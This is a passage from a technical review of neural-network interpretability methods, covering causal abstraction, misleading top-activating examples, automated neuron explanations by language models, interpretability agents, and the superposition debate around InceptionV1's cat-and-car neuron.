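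A successful edit also does not show that the model has learned the new fact in any broad sense. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that ROME scores much lower on tests of symmetry and synonymy than on the edited statement, in both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. It also reports that many individual facts lack the pattern that Meng and colleagues found on average.

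### Matching a network to any algorithm

Researchers often want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, not just that one direction matters. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) offers a theory for this, which is meant to keep the field from telling "just-so" stories. Researchers choose an algorithm with named intermediate variables and a map from the network's activations to those variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the two give the same output. The proportion of cases in which the outputs match is called the interchange intervention accuracy. In DAS the map is a rotation, but the theory does not require the map to be linear.

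Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the test is empty. If the map can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it perfectly. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always give different activations in every layer.
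- In every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps fit the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that the activations reveal exactly which input the network received. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore recover the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After an experimenter changes one of these variables, the reverse map only has to return some activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The map then contains all the steps of the algorithm, and the network may have solved the task in a completely different way.

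The proof shows that such a map exists but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on real networks. For the indirect-object task, they used an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. They reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, using reversible neural networks as maps. These models cannot do the task, so they do not satisfy the proof's last assumption. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model did not begin to learn the task until around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely.

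The flexible maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that were absent from training. They had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to represent the order of names. Flexible probes are prone to similar memorization. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even perfect agreement does not show where in the network each variable is represented.

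Restricting the map to linear functions helps but does not solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests a made-up rule that English does not have, in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". In Pythia-1B, the researchers found a linear map under which patching the subject's gender strongly changed the odds of a plural verb. The map joined a direction that separates "man" from "woman" to an unrelated direction that controls the verb. They call the result a parasite feature, and treat the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues as a special case. Neither direction in a parasite feature has to be disconnected or dormant, since the model may use both for other purposes.

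The second example from Sutter and colleagues is plausible, unlike the rule about gender. To add 27 and 64, a model might record whether to carry a one. Patching in the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should then change the answer from 91 to 81. A linear map made such patches work in Llama 3.1 8B. Yet when Sutter and colleagues removed the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 after removing random pairs. This is a good reason to doubt that those two dimensions hold the carry, but it doesn't prove that the model doesn't use them, because other parts could have compensated, as the backup heads do in GPT-2.

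### What makes an intervention informative

Several kinds of evidence support the direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the residual stream. Natural activations along it clearly separate the two name orders, and the S-inhibition heads write to it, as the circuit predicts. It is also close to the direction that most changes the name movers' attention, which the researchers calculated separately, using the model's gradients. The two have a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. DAS optimized only the final answer, so it did not directly favor a direction with these properties.

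Researchers can also look for a parasite feature by plotting unpatched activations together with the outputs that each region produces. For subject-verb agreement, Sutter and colleagues found that singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the carry example, sums with and without a carry were clearly separated, but both lay in a region where the answer does not change, and only the patch moved them out of it.

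A successful patch is also weaker evidence when the researcher could have tried many alternatives. A researcher who swaps the output of one head, chosen in advance, has little to adjust. A learned direction in GPT-2's MLP block has 3,072 adjustable numbers, and a neural network used as a map can have many more. A randomized control therefore needs to repeat the whole search, either on a network with random weights or for a rule the model certainly does not follow. It also needs to test the result on names or facts that the search has not used.

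## Explaining a neuron from its strongest examples

Researchers often describe a neuron based on the few texts that activate it most strongly, so the description also needs testing on new inputs. The pattern those texts share can depend on which dataset the researchers searched.

### Neuron 221

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset drawn from Wikipedia, other Wikipedia text, and BookCorpus, a collection of online novels. For each sentence, they kept the 768 numbers that the last layer produces for a marker at the start of the text. They call each number a neuron, although it is an entry in the layer's output, not an MLP neuron.

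The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly seemed to have a clear theme in each source, but not the same one:

| Source | Theme of the strongest examples |
|---|---|
| Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia question-answering set | Events introduced by a date |
| BookCorpus | Characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone who had searched only Quora would have had a plausible case for calling 221 the song neuron.

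To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look at each of 87 sets of ten sentences and say whether the sentences shared a pattern. Each set held a neuron's strongest examples, the strongest examples for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew the source of the sentences but not whether they were strongest examples or random ones.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern (%) | Annotators disagreed (%) |
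|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80 | 8 |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82 | 18 |
| At random | 29 | 14 | 38 |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sentences rarely shared one. But random directions produced them as often as neurons did, so a clear theme among a neuron's top ten examples is no evidence that the neuron is a natural unit of meaning. The study had too few sets to rule out a modest difference between neurons and random directions. The themes also changed from source to source, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct themes across the four sources.

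### Where the themes come from

The four sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The strongest Quora questions for neuron 221 therefore come from a different region than the strongest sentences from novels. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten furthest in some direction will often share a subject. That doesn't show that the direction represents the subject.

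Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the activations might hold a concept:

- A **global** concept has a direction along which it becomes more common wherever one starts.
- A **dataset-level** concept has such a direction only among sentences like those in one dataset.
- A **local** concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction that leads to more of them.

They looked for global and dataset-level directions by sorting each source's sentences by a neuron's activation, splitting them into five equal groups and counting how often a given word appeared in each group. If the five counts were in random order, they would rise or fall steadily 1.7 per cent of the time (2/5!). In any single source, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs passed this test, but only 1.9 per cent passed it in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, so BERT seems to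 have some global directions. However, the words that passed most often included "can", "is" and "was", which suggests that these directions track grammar or style more than the topics people notice in the top ten sentences.

The evidence for local concepts is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances between a neuron's strongest examples with the distances from each example to its nearest neighbours, using a score that is 1 when the two sets of distances match and 0 when they don't overlap. Neurons with a visible theme averaged 0.026 and the others 0.010. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0004), but both averages are close to 0, so the conclusion that themes come mainly from local clusters seems too strong.

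Unusual sentences also recur among the strongest examples. In the Quora data, the 1 per cent of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. Yet the changing themes persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10 per cent. Some of the remaining themes may have come from the annotators, who found between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns per direction on average.

### An optimal input that never occurs

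Instead of searching a dataset, researchers can generate the input that activates a neuron most, but this can mislead. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from the researcher Huszár. Suppose a neuron responds to Gaussian noise, images in which each pixel varies randomly around grey, like the static on an old television. Grey is the most likely value for each pixel, so the generated image may be a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

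The image that activates a neuron most can look very different from the images it usually responds to. Suppose each image has 10,000 pixels, each pixel x is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 (grey) and standard deviation 1, and the neuron's activation is 10,000 − ½Σx², which is the logarithm of the image's probability density plus a constant. A plain grey image gives an activation of 10,000. In a noise image, Σx² is close to 10,000, so the activation is about 5,000, almost always within a few hundred. A researcher who saw only the optimal image would probably call this a neuron for blank pictures and never learn that it responds to noise.

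### GPT-4 writes the explanations

People can't read top-ten lists for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to GPT-4. They worked at OpenAI and studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in total. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure, which has three steps:

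1. **Explain.** Run 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and find the five that contain the neuron's highest activations. Show GPT-4 these excerpts with the activation beside each token, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 the description and some new excerpts, without the activations, and have it predict the activation at every token.
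3. **Score.** Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the predictions are no help.

OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, about 0.3 per cent of the total, and said that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores fell in later layers. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in activations. Human explanations scored higher than GPT-4's but still low, perhaps partly because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

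People can still find such explanations convincing. Lee and colleagues rated GPT-4's explanations of neurons from the better-explained part of the network, using a display of each neuron's activations. Explanations from the original prompt received an average rating of 4.37 out of 5, but explanations from the same prompt for neurons of this kind had an average simulation score of only 0.23. The simulations used GPT-3.5, a weaker model, which may have lowered the score.

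### Scoring well without the explanation

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how Bills and colleagues could score an explanation either on random excerpts alone or on five random excerpts mixed with five that activate the neuron strongly. The mixture gives steadier scores, because a neuron that rarely activates may not do so in any random excerpt. But it overrepresents strong activations compared with typical text, which favours explanations that fit them.

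It also makes part of the answer available to anyone who knows how the test was built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, took 400 of the neurons and noticed that OpenAI's files list the five strong excerpts first. A rule based only on this order, without the explanation or the text, averaged a score of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. Chen found the rule after looking at the data, so its score is somewhat optimistic. The comparison shows that a score of 0.2 on such a test can come from knowing which excerpts are active, without knowing anything about which words activate the neuron. It doesn't show that GPT-4 used this shortcut, because GPT-4 did not have the order.

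Chen found similar clues in a newer test called fuzzing, which researchers use for directions from sparse autoencoders. A language model reads an explanation and a short text with some tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In Chen's reconstruction, which used GPT-2 data from Neuronpedia, a public website of explanations, texts where the direction was active had an average of 1.9 marked tokens, while the others had 3.6. On 500 held-out directions, a rule that used only the number of marked tokens got 90.2 per cent right, averaged over the two kinds of text, while the language models that read the explanations got 84.4 per cent.

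The models don't seem to have used the number of marks, and one of them scored about the same when Chen removed the clue. Chen also didn't show that published rankings of explanations were wrong. But a high score needs to be compared with that of the best rule that ignores the explanation. Another useful control is to shuffle the explanations, so that each direction gets one written for another. On ordinary passages without the clues, a commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the activations when it used the right explanation and 0.013 when it used a shuffled one. The explanations therefore contained information about the activations, although much less than a perfect description would.

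### False positives, misses and causal effect

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of GPT-4's best explanations, chosen at random from those that scored at least 0.8. They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that fit the description and on no others.

The claim can fail in two ways, so they built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each in a sentence. For misses, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted. They then calculated

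precision = (texts that fit and activate the neuron) / (texts that fit),

recall = (texts that fit and activate the neuron) / (texts that activate it).

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, so about a third of the texts that fitted an explanation did not activate the neuron, and half of the texts that activated it did not fit the explanation. GPT-4 had labelled one neuron "days of the week", but the neuron responded to "Wednesday" and not to "Thursday", and it also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

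In these tests, a neuron counted as active whenever its activation was above zero. This tends to raise precision, since even a faint response counts as a success, and to lower recall, since an explanation based on the strongest examples has to cover the faint responses too. The explanations were still clearly better than chance. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 for the right neurons and 0.00 when Huang and colleagues paired them with random neurons.

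The simulation score barely predicted which explanations would do well, with a correlation of −0.1 between it and F1. This is less surprising given that all 300 explanations came from the top of the score range. Huang and colleagues explain how the simulation test can miss a false positive. For example, a neuron might activate only on "2000" while its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The strong excerpts all contain "2000". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5 per cent. The explanation will therefore nearly always get a perfect score, although half of it is wrong.

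Vague wording also makes an explanation harder to refute, because a reader can interpret it to fit whatever the neuron does. More than 30 per cent of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it isn't clear whether one about pizza "and related food items" covers pasta.

Huang and colleagues also looked for causal effects, using tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is". If certain neurons carry the year, patching in their activations from "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer "2001". They patched different shares of the neurons, chosen in three ways: by how well GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept, by how selectively they activated on it, and at random. In most tasks, neurons chosen by explanation had about the same effect as random ones. For numbers, they had more effect than random ones but much less than those chosen by selectivity. The researchers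 found no neuron that could change the answer on its own in any task.

The comparison with selectivity is a little unfair, because that method could use the test inputs. OpenAI had also said that its explanations covered only what activates a neuron, not its later effects. For instance, a neuron that responds to full stops might signal a capital letter or help to count sentences. So the causal result does not contradict what Bills and colleagues had measured, but it is a good reason not to use their explanations to decide which neurons to edit.

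### Rare neurons and base rates

False positives matter more for a neuron that is rarely active. Suppose a neuron activates on 1 token in 1,000, and its explanation has 95 per cent sensitivity (another word for recall) and 95 per cent specificity, meaning that it correctly predicts silence for 95 per cent of the inactive tokens. Both figures sound good. In 100,000 tokens of ordinary text they give:

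| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation predicts activation | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Explanation predicts silence | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Precision is 95/5,090, or about 2 per cent. When the explanation says that the neuron will activate, it is wrong 98 times out of 100, because the inactive tokens are so numerous that 5 per cent of them swamp the 95 correct predictions. In general, if s is the sensitivity, c the specificity and b the share of tokens on which the neuron is active,

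precision = sb / [sb + (1 − c)(1 − b)].

The problem doesn't show up in a test set with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, because b is then 0.5 and precision is 95 per cent. It shows up only partly in a mixture of strong and random excerpts. If each of the five strong excerpts contains one active token and the random ones contain none, the same explanation has a precision of about 13 per cent over the 640 tokens.

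To reach even 50 per cent precision in ordinary text, the explanation would need a specificity of about 99.9 per cent, and confirming that would require testing it on many tokens where the neuron is inactive. If it makes no false predictions on 1,000 such tokens, its false-positive rate could still plausibly be 0.3 per cent. At that rate, with 95 per cent sensitivity, its precision would be only 24 per cent.

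### Better test inputs

The simplest improvement is to test on text from other sources, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia that promote a particular next word, and examined which attention heads activate them and when. For example, one head helps activate a neuron for "as" after phrases like "as early", but not after "such". Neo and colleagues tried to avoid the illusion Bolukbasi and colleagues described by drawing their examples from a varied corpus. They also showed GPT-4 both active and inactive cases, and tested its explanations on new text.

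With the best number of examples, the explanations for GPT-2 Large averaged 0.575 on a measure where guessing scores about 0.5. GPT-4 had particular trouble with heads that respond to any repeated phrase. The examples for these heads shared no words or topic, and GPT-4 suggested that one head responds to "a more complex context". Ablating the heads lowered the probability of the predicted word more when they were active than when they weren't. This supports the general account, but the changes were small. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that all their examples came from the neurons' highest activations.

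Testing an explanation across a neuron's full activation range requires samples of weak and moderate activations as well as strong ones. Researchers have had some incentive to leave out the weaker ones. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* notes that OpenAI got lower scores when it showed GPT-4 weaker activations. This may be because half the test excerpts contained strong activations, and it doesn't mean that the resulting explanations were worse for ordinary text. A researcher who samples equally from each part of the range must also weight the results by how common each part is, or the estimated precision will be too high.

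Inactive examples should include near misses. Random text is a poor test of the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" because it rarely contains either year. The research group EleutherAI notes that scoring methods in general favour recall, and that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision. It suggests taking counterexamples from the inputs of similar features. For the neuron that responds to "2000", near misses would include "1999", "2001" and a price of $2,000.

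A language model can also write the test sentences, as GPT-3.5 did for Huang and colleagues. This makes it possible to test rare words without searching millions of documents, but the sentences may cover only some of the ways to activate a neuron, so an explanation can do well on them and still miss others. OpenAI used invented counterexamples to improve explanations. GPT-4 revised its explanations based on how the neuron responded to the counterexamples, and this raised the scores.

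### Describing what a neuron does to the output

A description of the inputs that activate a neuron may explain little of its effect on the model's answers. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war. The input and output descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war" only when combined.

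They compared three sources of information for a language model that writes the descriptions:

- **Strongest examples**, as in OpenAI's project.
- **Vocabulary projection.** Multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores, after the model's usual normalization, and list the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This takes one matrix multiplication and no input text.
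- **Token change.** Fix the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random prompts, and list the tokens whose scores change most.

In one study, each description was tested by having another model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation. For MLP neurons in a version of Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions based on the examples that activated them most strongly passed 86 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for vocabulary projection and 74 per cent for token change. The test is easy, since a meaningless description would pass about half the time.

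To test the descriptions against the model's outputs, they amplified each feature while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, then asked a judge model which of the three sets of texts matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. On sparse-autoencoder features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly for 49 per cent of the descriptions from strongest examples, 57 per cent of those from vocabulary projection and 55 per cent of those from token change. Combining the sources generally worked best on both tests.

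The output test is useful for steering a model. But amplifying the feature may produce unnatural activations, so a claim about its role in normal use would need a further test, such as patching in values the feature takes on real text.

### Agents that run their own experiments

Language models have since begun to choose the experiments as well as write the explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain the parts of six published circuits, including the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2. The agent could view attention patterns, patch activations, see which next tokens a part makes more likely and write new prompts. It took an average of 14.2 such actions per part before writing a description. GPT-5 then judged which of the human researchers' descriptions the agent's matched.

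The agent often agreed with the human researchers, but a simpler system that wrote its descriptions in one go from a fixed set of results did about as well. The scoring covered only final answers and gave no credit when the agent tested a hypothesis on new kinds of sentence, so the comparison doesn't show that experimenting adds nothing.

The human descriptions are also an uncertain standard. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 examples of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases. An agent graded against the published label would have lost marks for rejecting it, even though that was a reasonable answer.

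A language model used to explain a network's components may also remember published findings about them. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, without access to experiments, it correctly listed the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and the four induction heads. For some of the other tasks, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts. Claude never mentioned recognizing the task while analysing the circuit, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper, so a reader could easily have missed that it already knew the circuit.

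Haklay and colleagues tested how much the systems relied on the experiments by mixing the results with increasing proportions of scrambled ones. Accuracy changed little until the scrambled share passed 70 per cent, then dropped sharply, so memory alone can't account for the accuracy. The steady accuracy below 70 per cent is harder to interpret, because the systems might have been recovering the pattern through the noise or filling gaps from memory.

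Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no human answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They exchanged the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, those that determine what it writes, and used the average change as the distance between the two heads. In a good grouping, each head is closer to the others in its group than to heads in other groups. They summarized this as a score between −1 and 1.

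Across five tasks, random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the human researchers' groups between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's groups between −0.13 and 0.07 on average. Groupings closer to the published ones mostly scored higher, but for the indirect-object circuit in Pythia-160M, agreement and score were almost unrelated. The score can help researchers choose between several runs of an agent on a circuit that nobody has studied. But it depends only on which heads are grouped together, so an agent that grouped all the name movers correctly but described them as verb detectors would score the same as one that described them correctly.

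## The cat-and-car neuron and the idea of superposition

Anyone who describes a neuron assumes there is something coherent to describe. This assumption comes largely from work on image classifiers, where many neurons seem to respond to recognizable things. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars did much to undermine this assumption and helped persuade researchers that networks pack unrelated features together. In October 2026, one of the researchers who had made that case argued that they had misread the evidence.

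### Neurons as concept detectors

Researchers borrowed the search for a neuron's strongest examples from visual neuroscience. Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the labelling of neurons in *Network Dissection* (2017). A neuron in a convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so it has an activation at each position. They marked the regions where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared them with regions that people had labelled with concepts such as "lamp" and "grass". They divided the area where the two sets of regions overlapped by the total area the sets covered together, and called the neuron a detector for the concept if the result was above 0.04. If the two sets are equal in area, an overlap of about 8 per cent of each set is enough.

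In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already questioned whether neurons were special. They found that the images that most strongly activate a random direction seem to have as much in common as those that most strongly activate a single neuron. In *Network Dissection*, however, Bau and colleagues found that fewer units matched a concept after they randomly rotated a layer's activations. So neurons in image classifiers seem to match human concepts better than random directions do, at least by that measure, which only captures correlation.

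According to Leavitt and Morcos, pictures of what activates a neuron can encourage people to assume that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network. Ablating the neuron can test the second assumption.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ran such a test in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They defined a neuron's class selectivity as

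(μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its mean activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its mean activation on all other classes. A neuron that averages 4 on tabby cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.6. They found that ablating highly selective neurons hurt accuracy no more than ablating others. A neuron that responds clearly to one class is easy to label, but the label is no guide to how much the network depends on it.

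However, overall accuracy can hide a neuron's importance to a single class. If there are 1,000 equally common classes and removing a neuron ruins accuracy on one class and no others, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured accuracy on each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), and found that removing one neuron could significantly reduce accuracy on particular classes while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. So selective neurons may matter for recognizing the things they respond to.

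In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos also changed selectivity during training, reducing it by a factor of 2.5 in a network that classifies small photographs without lowering accuracy on test images. A network can evidently do well with neurons that are much less selective, but we can't infer from this what selective neurons do in a network that has them.

### Cats, cars and dogs in InceptionV1

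In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the most influential defence of studying neurons one at a time. They proposed that features are directions, and that these directions often correspond to individual neurons. Most of their examples came from InceptionV1, a 2014 classifier of ImageNet photographs.

Their best case was a family of curve detectors, each responding to curves at a different angle. They looked at the images that activated each neuron most, but they also tested the neurons on artificial curves, rotated photographs until one neuron stopped responding and the next started, and checked that neurons in later layers used the curve detectors to detect circles and spirals. They also set all the weights by hand according to their explanation, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Together, these tests make it hard to dismiss the explanation as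 a pattern in a few pictures.

Olah and colleagues were generally optimistic, but not about neuron 4e:55, which responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They denied that these shared some subtle property. The images they generated to activate the neuron strongly showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle to reading circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which a researcher can't consider separately.

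A second example suggested how such neurons might arise. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues found that this neuron's output went to several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, and that the next layer had no equally pure car neuron. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so the network has many dog neurons. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, and the researchers suggested that the network could save neurons by using the same ones for both, with later layers distinguishing between them. They called this sharing of neurons superposition.

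### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied the idea mathematically in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then recover the list as

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

With three features and two dimensions, the features cannot all have perpendicular directions. They can be spread out evenly:

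w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

These are the columns of W. Any two of them are 120 degrees apart, so their dot product is cos 120° = −0.5. Suppose b is zero and each feature is either 0 or 1. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction and applies ReLU.

| Active features | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU | Total squared error |
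|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When one feature is active, its overlap with the others produces false readings of −0.5, which ReLU removes because they are negative. When two are active, each halves the other's reading. When all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

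Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. If each is active independently with probability p, the expected squared error is

0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The obvious alternative is to store two features perfectly and always guess the average value, p, for the third. This gives an expected error of p(1 − p), which equals the error from sharing at p = 1/3. At p = 0.01, sharing gives an error of about 0.00015, while dropping a feature gives 0.0099, about 65 times as much. At p = 0.5, sharing is worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.25 for dropping a feature.

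Rarity alone would not make superposition worthwhile in this network, because without ReLU every active feature would leave its two false readings in the output. The expected error would then be 1.5p + 1.5p², or about 0.015 at p = 0.01, and dropping a feature would give a lower error.

The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained roughly matched this calculation. When features were common, the networks represented the most important ones in perpendicular directions and left out the rest. When features were rare, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, often arranging them in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n.

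The experiments show that training can produce superposition when it reduces error, but not that superposition produced the cat-and-car neuron. The worked example has no neurons in the sense used here, because h has no nonlinearity and is closer to a small residual stream. Elhage and colleagues also trained other small networks with ReLU neurons in the middle, and some of these neurons became polysemantic as features got rarer. But much of the evidence for superposition in a real image classifier still came from the car circuit.

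### Whether anything reads the hidden car

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the AI company Goodfire, returned to both examples in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he describes as informal and a working hypothesis. He says the car circuit was the only one of its kind he ever saw, and he knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. He also argues that nothing in the later layers reads the supposed combination.

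A claim of superposition is open to challenge unless a later neuron tells the overlapping features apart. For example, four dog neurons might each normally respond to one breed, while a car activates all four at a strength of 1. A later neuron can detect the car by adding the four activations and subtracting 3. A car gives 4 − 3 = 1, while a single dog gives 1 − 3 = −2, which ReLU turns into zero. If no later neuron has weights that do something similar, the car's pattern may exist without the network using it as a sign of a car.

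*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, describes a different interpretation from Cammarata's team. Automated agents traced gradients through the circuit and ablated parts of it. The team concluded that the so-called dog neurons respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, and that the car signal picks up this information and continues to later circuits, some for cars and some for dogs.

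This argument has more direct causal support than Cammarata's others. But the result makes "nothing reads that combination" harder to interpret. If information about cars reaches the later car circuits through these neurons, something does read them. The disagreement must be about whether that something reads "car" from the whole pattern, or reads "facing the camera" from individual neurons and gets wheels and windows from elsewhere. Ablating the neurons could damage car recognition in either case.

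Other tests could distinguish between the two accounts. If the neurons detect things that face the camera, a car seen from the side should activate them much less than one seen from the front, and an owl looking into the lens should activate them too. If they carry a general car feature, the side view should still activate them. One could also compare the incoming weights of every neuron in the next layer with the car's pattern, and with random patterns as a control. Finding no match this way would be better evidence that no neuron uses the pattern than simply not having noticed one, especially as Olah and colleagues acknowledged that even the curve circuit had many small weights they did not understand.

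### A shape that cats and car fronts share

Cammarata interprets 4e:55 as a detector of V shapes. According to 雷峰网, his team found that pointed fox faces, flames, car fronts and V-shaped jets from fireboats all activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces lower its activation. They used a newer way of generating images that stays closer to how real photographs activate the neuron. On this account, the older images contained whiskers because ImageNet has so many animals that an optimizer maximizing activation tends to add animal parts, even if the neuron mainly responds to the outline.

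Cammarata finds a shared property using generated images, which Olah and colleagues had used to rule one out. Both conclusions depend heavily on what a researcher sees in a picture. The newer evidence is somewhat better, because it includes inputs that suppress the neuron and objects that are neither cats nor cars. The V-shape explanation is still open to the problem it is meant to fix, since someone who has thought of a V can find one in many photographs. The explanation also needs to account for the cat legs.

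A fair comparison would include images on which the two explanations disagree:

| Image | If the neuron detects V shapes | If it detects cats and car fronts |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat face | Active | Active |
| Wedge-shaped car front | Active | Active |
| Round cat face | Inactive | Active |
| Flat-fronted van | Inactive | Active |
| V-shaped jet of water | Active | Inactive |
| Ball | Inactive | Inactive |

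If a neuron's strongest examples are mostly pointed cats and wedge-shaped cars, they can't show which of these accounts is right. Testing the neuron on the round cat face, the flat-fronted van and the jet of water can, particularly if people who don't know its activations choose the images and judge their shapes. Plain drawings of V shapes at different angles would also help show whether the outline is enough to activate the neuron without fur or metal, just as artificial curves did for the curve detectors. The neuron may respond partly to the shape and partly to cats.

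The example can lead to two opposite errors. Someone who sees only the cat faces and names 4e:55 "the cat neuron" assumes that a neuron has one meaning and that the first plausible label describes it. Someone who sees cats and cars and calls the neuron an arbitrary mixture assumes that objects with different names have nothing in common. Looking at more varied photographs would soon reveal the first error but not the second, because every new kind of object would look like more evidence of a mixture. To find the second error, a researcher has to propose a shared property and test it.

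Even evidence about how a network produces each of a neuron's responses may not show whether the neuron detects one feature or several. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits polysemantic neurons into separate features by identifying the relevant circuits. This makes sense if the neuron detects unrelated things. But a neuron that detects V shapes might receive its input from fur edges in one photograph and from metal edges in another, so the circuits would differ even though the neuron was detecting the same shape both times.

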